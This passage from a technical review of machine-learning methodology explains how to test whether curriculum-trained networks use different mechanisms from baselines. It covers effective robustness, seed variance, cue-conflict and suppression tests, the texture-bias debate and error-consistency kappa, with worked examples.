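Researchers who compare image classifiers face a similar problem, since a network with better in-distribution accuracy usually has better OOD accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for this with a measure called effective robustness:

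ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are network f's in-distribution and OOD accuracies, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary network with in-distribution accuracy x. To estimate β, they fit a straight line to many ordinary networks on a logit scale:

logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose a = 1 and b = −ln 3, so that the odds on the OOD set are one third of the in-distribution odds. A baseline network with 75% in-distribution accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, and it scores 50% on the OOD set, as the line predicts. A curriculum network has 90% in-distribution accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts OOD odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%. If the curriculum network scores 80%, its effective robustness is 5 points. It leads the baseline network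 by 30 points on the OOD set, but an ordinary network with the same in-distribution accuracy would lead by 25.

This method matches networks by performance, as matching on loss does, but it uses a fitted curve instead of a single baseline checkpoint. Because the curve averages over many networks, one lucky checkpoint has less influence.

Some researchers use a probit scale instead, which replaces the logit with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a simple model in which straight lines arise on this scale. Each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a network classifies an image of difficulty d correctly with probability Φ(s − d), then

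Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²).

In this model, the probit of a network's accuracy on any test set is a linear function of its skill, s, so plotting the probits for two test sets against each other puts the networks on a line. A network that is only further along in training has a higher s but stays on the line. A network off the line must differ from the others in something besides s. The line is therefore what we would expect if networks differed only in how fast they learn.

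Real classifiers follow such lines closely. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The fit had an r² of 1.00 on a newly collected version of the test set and 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings. The main exceptions were some networks trained on much more data, which had an effective robustness of 1 to 2 points. However, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) finds that larger training sets of the same kind move networks along the line without changing it, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports the same for random subsets of a training set. These results suggest that the measure has good specificity, although using a smaller data set isn't the same as training for fewer steps.

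Effective robustness may miss differences in mechanism. The 78 networks range from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent architectures, and they probably don't all work the same way inside. An effective robustness of zero is therefore poor evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

The line is also only an empirical pattern. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that two straight segments fit the accuracies of 66 ImageNet networks, plotted as plain percentages, about as well as one line fits them on the probit scale. The choice of baseline also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to networks trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, another photo collection. For a curriculum, the natural baseline is a set of runs on the same data in random order, including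 all their checkpoints.

Late checkpoints are important because longer training can itself break the usual relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, with some labels deliberately wrong. The relation broke down when the networks fitted the wrong labels, but it held when training stopped earlier. A curriculum run that fits the wrong labels sooner could therefore deviate from a line fitted to early baseline checkpoints only because it learns faster.

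### Equal test scores, different generalization

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much OOD behaviour can vary between runs with nearly equal test scores. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Accuracy on held-out examples from MNLI, the training data set, ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

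The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shallow strategies. One such strategy is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A network that does this will wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across networks, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

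All 100 runs used randomly ordered data, so a single curriculum run that scored 20 points above their mean on these pairs would be unremarkable. Showing an effect of that size would take several curriculum runs.

Every run in the experiment stopped after three passes through the data, so the low-scoring networks may only have been behind. Later work makes this less likely. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A low-scoring network would have to leave its basin to join the others. Training is noisy, so this is possible, but we wouldn't expect it to be necessary if the network were just further back on the same path.

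D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem is general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine this rate but not β and D separately. Both β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 give growth of 0.3 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. More training on the early data would never favour either pair, so the two models do not differ because one is less trained than the other.

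D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

They also checked whether this variation could be due to chance or explained by in-distribution accuracy. For the corrupted images, none of the correlations between OOD and in-distribution accuracy was clearly different from zero, so the networks with the best OOD scores were not simply those with the best in-distribution accuracy. For ObjectNet, they compared the spread of scores with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. The actual spread was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002), but on ordinary ImageNet images it was not (p = 0.203). Both checks are useful for curriculum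 runs, although neither rules out the possibility that OOD accuracy lags behind in-distribution accuracy during training.

### Hierarchical and linear rules

If a network fails an out-of-distribution test only because it is learning more slowly, it should improve with more training. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) give evidence that some networks instead settle on a different rule. They used the question task from Murty and colleagues' experiments and trained networks with 50 random seeds on each version of the training data. All the networks had perfect accuracy on in-distribution inputs.

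Besides questions, the training data could contain statements that the network only had to repeat. In some of these statements, a clause interrupts the main sentence, like "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn example. Without statements of this kind, none of the networks trained from 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the repeated statements were of this kind, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. The questions were the same in both cases, so the statements determined which rule the networks applied to questions.

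Qin and colleagues also measured how much OOD accuracy fluctuated, using the average absolute change between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Runs with little fluctuation ended at either 0% or 100%, while the others swung between the two rules during training. Accuracy that stays near 0% for all 300,000 steps is much better evidence of a different rule than a score of 0% at a single checkpoint. In an unstable run, the score at a single checkpoint is weak evidence for either rule.

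The variety of the data also mattered. With fewer than five sentence structures among the repeated statements, the networks memorized the structures and did not learn a general rule. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. An easy-first curriculum might begin with a similarly narrow range of structures, but Qin and colleagues changed the content of the data and not its order, so it remains open whether a narrow early phase has a lasting effect.

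Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reran the question task with 80 seeds per setting in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. When 90% of the repeated statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% OOD accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so it is not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong.

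With results like these, comparing one curriculum run with one baseline run is almost worthless. If half of the baseline seeds learn each rule, two random baseline runs will differ by 100 points half the time. Averages can also mislead, because a rise in mean OOD accuracy from 40% to 80% may mean that the hierarchical rule appeared in eight seeds out of ten instead of four. The curriculum would then have changed how often each mechanism appears, without producing one that the baseline cannot learn. Researchers should therefore report the score of every seed.

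### When OOD scores mislead

An out-of-distribution test can't distinguish networks if nearly all fail it or nearly all pass. McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks all scored between 0% and 4% on HANS pairs such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers". Someone who had tested only these passive sentences would have concluded that the networks generalized alike.

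A floor in test accuracy can also create a false difference between networks. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet performed near chance on this set, but above that level, accuracy on the set rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. If a researcher extended the flat part of this curve, every network beyond the bend would appear to have unusual effective robustness, even if its ImageNet-A score were typical for its ImageNet accuracy.

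Unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily separate the candidate mechanisms. In the toy task, very large red circles would be out of distribution, but the colour rule and the shape rule both give them label 1. Similarly, HANS includes pairs where the word-overlap strategy gives the right answer, and average accuracy across the main categories of these pairs ranged only from 93% to 100%. The choice between tests with a similar purpose can also change the conclusion. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares image benchmarks for methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading cues. Methods that did better on one benchmark, Waterbirds, tended to do worse on another, NICO++.

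Networks with different mechanisms can also have equal OOD scores. In the toy task, the conjunction network outputs 1 only for red circles, while another network might output 1 for anything red or circular. If shape determines the correct label, the conjunction network gets red squares right and blue circles wrong, and the other network does the opposite. On a test set with equal numbers of red squares and blue circles and nothing else, both score 50%, although they disagree on every image. Separate scores for red squares and blue circles would reveal the difference.

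Separate scores can't distinguish networks that give the same outputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, a network could check either that the brackets nested properly or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The out-of-distribution strings had equal numbers of each but did not nest properly.

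Many networks followed the nesting rule on these strings, but they did so in different ways. The researchers forced every attention head, the component that determines which earlier symbols a transformer draws on, to attend equally to all earlier symbols. OOD accuracy fell in networks with heads that always focused on nesting violations, but rose in networks with heads whose focus depended on the last bracket, so the second kind of head had been making those networks follow the rule less reliably. Accuracy on strings like those in training fell by only 0.6% on average. An OOD test can therefore show that two networks follow the same rule, but not that they implement it in the same way.

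### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

To choose a useful test set, one can write each candidate mechanism as an explicit rule, work out its answer for different kinds of input, and keep the kinds on which the rules disagree. The candidates should include more than the two obvious ones. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiments, some one-layer networks accepted any out-of-distribution string that began with an opening bracket, which follows neither the nesting rule nor the counting rule.

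| String | In training? | Nesting rule | Counting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| `())` | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| `))((` | no | reject | accept | reject |
| `())(()` | no | reject | accept | accept |

If a test includes both strings like `))((` and strings like `())(()`, each rule produces a different pattern of answers. The nesting and first-bracket rules give the same answers on the first kind of string, and the counting and first-bracket rules give the same answers on the second, so neither kind is enough alone.

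The first-bracket rule gives wrong answers on training strings like `())`, yet the networks that followed it on strings outside the training distribution were at least 99% accurate within it. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that these networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. One-layer networks that ended with the counting rule often passed through a similar phase. A researcher who found the first-bracket rule in one run and the counting rule in another would therefore have to follow both runs for longer before concluding that their mechanisms differ.

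Reversing an association from training often makes the candidate mechanisms give different answers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on prompts biased so that particular tokens tended to play particular roles, then tested them with the roles reversed. The reversal should cause errors in a model that had learned which token usually plays which role, but not in one that had learned the abstract rule. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed test when trained on fully biased prompts, while models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias. Images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another apply the same idea to vision. Inputs longer than any in training can also separate rules for tasks such as tracking permutations.

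The test also needs controls, equally unfamiliar inputs on which all the candidates give the same answer. In the toy task, if the conflict images are red squares and blue circles in a new drawing style, the controls are red circles and blue squares in that style. A network that fails on the controls does not process the new style correctly, so its answers to the conflict images are little evidence of whether it uses colour or shape.

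Finally, the test should clearly separate networks already known to use different mechanisms, such as the one trained on grey shapes and the one trained on patches of colour. If it doesn't, similar results for the curriculum and baseline runs are no evidence that they share a mechanism.

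## Tests of which cue a network relies on

In conflict images, such as red squares, two cues favor different answers, and the network's answer depends on which cue outweighs the other. A cue that is outweighed in every conflict image may still contribute to most answers on ordinary images, so researchers need a definition of reliance that doesn't depend on conflict.

A network's reliance on a cue is the change in its output when that cue changes and everything else in the input stays the same. In the toy task, where f(c, s) is the output for colour c and shape s,

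reliance on colour = average of |f(c, s) − f(1 − c, s)| over the tested images.

The colour network has a reliance of 1 on colour and 0 on shape. For the conjunction network, a new colour changes the output for circles but not for squares, so its reliance on colour is 0.5. Its reliance on shape is also 0.5. The veto network has the same outputs as the conjunction network and therefore the same reliance values, so equal reliance does not imply the same internal computation.

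### A decodable cue may have no effect on the output

A cue can be present in a network's activations without affecting its answers. Researchers check whether a cue is present by training a probe, a small model that predicts the cue from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the cue is decodable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used inputs with an easy and a hard cue. Their probes identified the easy cue in untrained networks with about 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

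Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, froze ten image representations and trained a linear classifier on each to recognize handwritten digits with textured strokes. On images where texture and digit conflicted, the classifiers chose the texture's class 5.1% of the time if texture had matched the digit only at chance level during training, and 97.5% of the time if it had always matched. The representations were the same in both cases, so texture was equally decodable from them.

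Decodability and reliance can still change together. Hermann and Lampinen found that the hard cue became much less decodable when the easy cue was more predictive, even with nonlinear probes. A change in decodability is therefore a reason to test reliance, but it does not establish a change in reliance by itself.

### Conflict, suppression and counterfactual edits

In a conflict test, a researcher shows the network images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, then counts how often its labels match the shape, the texture or neither.

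In a suppression test, the cues still agree, but the researcher weakens one of them, for example by blurring the texture or shuffling pieces of the image to break up the shape. The researcher then divides accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the originals to get the retained accuracy. Low retained accuracy suggests that the network needs the weakened cue.

Counterfactual edits change one input at a time. The researcher copies an image of a red circle, changes only the circle's color to blue, and records how the network's output changes. The average change over many images is the reliance defined above, and the individual changes show where the cue matters (for the conjunction network, only on circles). To measure any effect of the editing itself, the researcher also tests a copy repainted in the original red.

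It is harder to change one cue in a natural photograph without changing others. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines reliance on a cue using pairs of samples that have different values of it. A network that wrongly relies on the cue gives matching outputs on fewer of these pairs. But unless the samples in each pair are otherwise alike, another cue could cause the difference in outputs.

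The three tests can disagree. Suppose a network gives some points to the label that matches the colour and some to the label that matches the shape, then chooses the label with more points. The three networks below all give the correct label a lead of 5 points on ordinary images, so their losses are equal.

| Points for colour, shape | Shape answers in conflict | Accuracy without colour | Accuracy without shape | Change in lead after editing colour | Change in lead after editing shape |
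|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 5, 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 2.4, 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Only the edits reveal all the differences between the three networks. In the conflict test, the 3–2 network gets the same result as the 5–0 network, which ignores shape, and the opposite result from the 2.4–2.6 network, even though the 3–2 and 2.4–2.6 networks weigh the cues similarly. Suppression separates the 5–0 network from the other two but doesn't distinguish those two from each other, because both can work with either cue alone.

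Differences in training speed can also distort the results of edits. If further training doubled both numbers in the 3–2 network, its labels would stay the same, but the edits would change the lead by 12 and 8 points instead of 6 and 4. The network would seem more reliant on both cues when it had only become more confident. This is another reason to compare runs at equal loss.

Two tests of texture reliance gave opposite rankings in Park and colleagues' experiments. They added texture overlays to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained classifiers on frozen representations. When the texture was perfectly predictive, the classifiers followed it on 85.5% of conflict images and scored 35.6% without it. Classifiers trained on degraded images with an equally predictive texture followed it on 77.3% of conflict images but scored only 12.9% without it, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The first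 group therefore ranks as more reliant on texture in the conflict test but less reliant in the suppression test. The second group had probably learned too little about the objects to classify them without the texture.

### What the conflict score leaves out

Researchers usually summarize a conflict test with a single score:

shape score = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

The shape score discards every answer that matches neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one network identifies the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, while another does so on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape score of 80%, although the second network identifies each cue ten times as often. On 1,000 images, the first network's score would be based on only 100 answers, and the second's on all 1,000.

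A higher shape score may mean only that the network has become worse at recognizing texture. Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2. On the standard conflict test, the networks' preference for shape grew, but in the researchers' own tests, sensitivity to both cues fell.

The score also depends on which labels the network may choose. On the standard conflict images, Kim and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet chose the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time, on average, when all labels were available. When only a preselected set of labels counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape score of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

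Kim and colleagues instead measure sensitivity to each cue by the rank of its class among all the labels:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct shape class on image i. A class in second place contributes 1/2 and one in hundredth place 1/100, although plain accuracy would count both as 0. A simpler precaution is to report the shares of shape, texture and other answers separately.

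### The dispute over texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) popularized the conflict score. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, shape accounted for 95.9% among ten human observers, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other CNNs.

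Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape score rose to 81%. To check that stylizing removes local texture information, they used networks that can only process patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among these networks' top five guesses for 70.0% of images when they were trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for only 10.0% when they were trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

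This pair of ResNet-50s is a useful test case because the researchers deliberately made texture uninformative for one of them. The network trained on stylized images had a much higher shape score than the other, but was less accurate on ordinary images (60.2% against the other's 76.1%), so a difference in progress on ImageNet doesn't explain the result well.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the transferred "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture. The human observers chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have favoured shape.

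Their own experiment suppressed cues in 800 photographs from 16 classes. They shuffled the squares of a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and those of a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They also smoothed surfaces with an edge-preserving filter to suppress texture, and removed colour. The table shows the accuracy retained after each change.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
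|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. They suggest that Geirhos and colleagues' networks may have relied on local shape too. If so, the dispute is partly about whether a small piece of outline counts as shape or texture. They acknowledge that their transformations never remove a cue completely and can add artefacts, such as the edges between shuffled squares.

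Replies in 2026 reached different conclusions. Kim and colleagues built a new set of images with separate, clearly recognizable shape and texture cues. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the standard conflict images to 0.49 on the new ones. This drop supports Burgert and colleagues.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling patches may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. To measure the damage, they describe each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and compute J, the scatter between classes divided by the scatter within them. The damage done by a transformation is

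SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

When Jiang and colleagues compared transformations at equal SDI, all five of their CNNs kept less accuracy when blurring suppressed texture than when a distortion suppressed shape. This reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found. But Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, which may account for part of the reversal. Before matching on SDI, with each transformation at one fixed strength, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur (64.1% against 72.3% for ResNet-50). The handcrafted features may also miss damage that matters to a trained network.

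Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, used stimuli similar to those in the toy task, such as striped squares and dotted circles, so networks could solve the training task using either shape or texture. When the two cues conflicted, the networks classified by texture, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam attributes this to the architecture of CNNs and argues that changing the training data changes their behaviour but not their mechanism. Training on Stylized-ImageNet can change behaviour a lot, but a behavioural test can't determine whether the mechanism changed too.

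A shape score of 22% therefore applies only to the network, images and permitted labels used in the test, and it does not establish that the network's mechanism is "texture recognition". Comparing a curriculum run with its baseline is easier than classifying either one, because both are tested on the same flawed images, but the flaws may not cancel if one network performs better on artificial images. A difference that also appears under suppression or counterfactual editing is much better evidence that the mechanisms differ, especially since a small change in the relative weight of two cues can move the conflict score from 0% to 100%.

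### Simple cues often come first

Even if the curriculum run relies less on a shortcut than the baseline at the same step, the baseline might also stop relying on it with more training, because networks often learn simple cues before complicated ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, state a version of this idea as a conjecture. Let I(F_t; Y) be the information that the network's predictions at step t carry about the labels, and let μ(F_t; G_i) be the part of it that a simpler classifier G_i accounts for. For a series of increasingly complex classifiers, there are increasing times T_i such that

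μ(F_t; G_i) ≈ I(F_t; Y) up to T_i, and μ(F_t; G_i) ≈ I(G_i; Y) afterwards.

Up to T_i, the simple classifier accounts for nearly all of the network's performance. After that, the network retains the performance that the simple classifier accounts for and adds to it. Experiments on CIFAR-10 that used shallower CNNs as the simpler classifiers supported this pattern. But the right measure of complexity remains unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights, so we can't use the conjecture to predict which of two cues a network will learn first.

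Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture in *SGD learning on neural networks* that, for idealized data, the time to learn a function that depends on only a few of d inputs grows roughly as d^max(Leap, 2). The leap is the largest number of new inputs the network must combine at once, given those it already uses. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds only one new input. With d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first would take about 1,000,000 steps and the second about 10,000. They prove a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks, which learn to use the relevant inputs in sequence.

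A network's reliance on the easy cue can also rise and then fall within a single run. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the easy cue predicted the label 65% of the time and the hard cue 90%. The networks learned the easy cue first, but their use of it and its decodability peaked early, then declined as they learned the hard cue. This is compatible with the finding that networks keep what the simple classifier got right, because a network that switches from colour to shape can still correctly classify the images that colour alone would have got right.

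Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a larger model in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*. They followed a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, over 65 passes through its training data. Its texture bias on Geirhos and colleagues' images was strong early in training and then fell. The correlation between texture bias and classification accuracy was −0.737. The test forced the model to choose between a caption for the shape and a caption for the texture, so it could not measure how often the model would have chosen neither.

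Further training can also increase reliance on a shortcut. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on photographs with texture overlays. Networks that first saw mostly unreliable textures followed texture on 6.8% of conflict images. After one pass through data with a highly predictive texture, they followed it on 82.7%, and after 48 passes, on 100%. The effect of a shortcut being ahead of other cues therefore depends on whether the network can reach a low loss with the shortcut alone or eventually needs another cue.

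The order in which a network learns cues can affect how it represents them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that easy cues take up more of a network's representation than hard ones, partly because the network learns the hard ones later. When networks learned the hard cue first, the gap disappeared in an analysis that counted all the input patterns relevant to that cue. A curriculum could produce this kind of gap, perhaps without changing how much the network relies on each cue.

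### Reliance plotted against loss

If a curriculum only speeds up training, its curve of reliance against reference loss should match the baseline's, as in case A of the earlier matched-loss example. Suppose the baseline's reliance on colour rises to 0.6 at a loss of 0.5 and falls to 0.2 at a loss of 0.3. A curriculum run that reaches the same peak at the same loss in half as many steps fits the speed-only hypothesis. If the run's reliance on colour never exceeds 0.2, the hypothesis doesn't fit, because the run skips a state that the baseline passes through.

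Reliance alone can't align these runs, because the baseline's reliance passes through most values twice, once rising and once falling. It is better to plot reliance on colour and reliance on shape separately against loss, because if only one of them differs between the runs, the combined score could hide which one.

To show that the final mechanisms differ, researchers should look for a gap between the curves that persists after both the loss and the reliance have levelled off. If the curves separate and later meet, the runs took different routes to the same reliance. Park and colleagues' overlay experiments suggest that the curves do meet. Networks first trained on images whose texture matched the label 10% or 75% of the time followed texture on 6.8% and 74.7% of conflict images, respectively. After 48 passes through data with a highly predictive texture, both figures were 100%. The experiments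 compare networks after equal amounts of training, so they don't rule out that the networks learned at different speeds along the way.

Another of Park and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a matched comparison. On synthetic shapes, a small CNN with ordinary training had 89.4% accuracy when the cues agreed and followed texture on 87.9% of conflict images. A network trained with random textures early on had nearly the same accuracy, 87.7%, but followed texture on only 10.2% of conflict images. One network being further along in training is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the random textures also changed the content of the data, so the order of the examples alone may not have this effect.

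The relation between accuracy and reliance on shape varies between groups of networks. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found that shape bias and accuracy were positively correlated across 624 ImageNet models. Kim and colleagues also found a positive correlation on the standard conflict images when they varied the architecture, but a negative one when they varied only the training method of a ResNet-50. A general rule that more accurate networks rely more on shape therefore can't replace a baseline.

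Noise is a particular problem for conflict scores. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) followed 15 copies of an image classifier and found that shape bias fluctuated by up to three standard deviations within a run. If a score jumps when one cue overtakes another, a slight mismatch in loss between two networks can also produce a large false gap in their scores. Averaging helps, as it does with noisy losses. Measuring the change in the network's confidence after an edit also helps, because it avoids the jump.

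## Agreement on individual inputs

A researcher can test whether a network relies on a cue only if they have thought of the cue and can alter it. Comparing two networks' answers on each input requires no list of cues, and it can reveal differences that don't show up in their accuracies. Two networks that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 images both make 100 errors, but they could get the same 100 images wrong or have no errors in common.

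*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry. Two runs with different seeds had the same error score, 0.039, but disagreed on 17 of the 1,000 test items. Across twelve runs, 92.0% of the items were right every time, 1.8% were never right, and 6.2% varied from run to run.

### Error consistency

The obvious measure is the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, but this share is high for any two accurate networks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of inputs even if their errors are independent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this chance agreement. If the networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent,

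expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second that both are wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing people's ratings, applied to whether each answer is right. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and a κ of 1 means the networks fail on exactly the same inputs. In the toy task, the network that accepts only red circles and the one that accepts anything red or circular both score 50% on the conflict images but never agree, so their κ is −1.

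Suppose two networks each have 90% accuracy and agree on 92% of the images. Expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so κ = 0.10/0.18 = 0.56.

Now suppose a curriculum network has an accuracy of 0.95 and a baseline network 0.80, and the baseline also fails on every image that the curriculum network gets wrong. They differ only on the 15% of images that the curriculum network alone gets right, so observed agreement is 0.85. Expected agreement is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77, and κ is only 0.08/0.23 = 0.35. For 1,000 images, the two pairs look like this:

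| Accuracies | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 860 | 80 | 60 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The pair with unequal accuracies has the lower κ, although its errors overlap as much as possible. Agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, which is 0.85 here. We would also expect this overlap if the curriculum run were simply ahead, since networks tend to learn examples in a similar order, as Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall found in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019). A researcher who took the κ of 0.35 at face value would then mistake faster learning for a different strategy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports the same problem in real data, where κ was low for networks with very different accuracies.

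Matching the runs by loss largely avoids this. If the baseline later reaches 95% accuracy and shares 40 of its 50 errors with the curriculum checkpoint, κ rises to 0.79. When no match exists, it helps to report the share of the better network's errors that the worse one also makes. This share is 100% for the pair with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80, and 60% for the pair with accuracies of 0.90. If the errors were independent, the shares would be 20% and 10%.

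### Disagreement between seeds

Networks trained with the same recipe can disagree as much as a curriculum network and a baseline with a κ of 0.56. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with different seeds, and found that the share of test images that two networks labeled differently was about equal to their test error. By that rule, two networks with 90% accuracy would label about 10% of images differently, which puts κ at 0.44, or somewhat higher if some of the disagreements are between two wrong labels. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that such disagreement can arise whenever training is random and the class of models isn't convex.

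A researcher therefore has to compare the κ between curriculum and baseline runs with the κ between baseline seeds at the same loss. If the first is clearly lower, the curriculum networks compute different functions from the baseline networks on those inputs. To judge whether the mechanisms differ too, the researcher has to look at which inputs the networks disagree on, because disagreements concentrated on red squares are better evidence of different rules than disagreements scattered over ambiguous images.

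Small differences in accuracy don't reliably show which run is ahead. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), networks trained with identical settings had an average accuracy of 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. After long training, however, the networks that did well on one part of the test data did hardly better than average on another. Matching runs on one large set of examples and measuring κ on a different set is safer, because a checkpoint's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

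### Confidence intervals

The value of κ also depends on which images are in the test set. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, estimate the resulting uncertainty with a bootstrap. They randomly draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, keeping both networks' answers to each image together. They recompute κ, repeat this many times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval.

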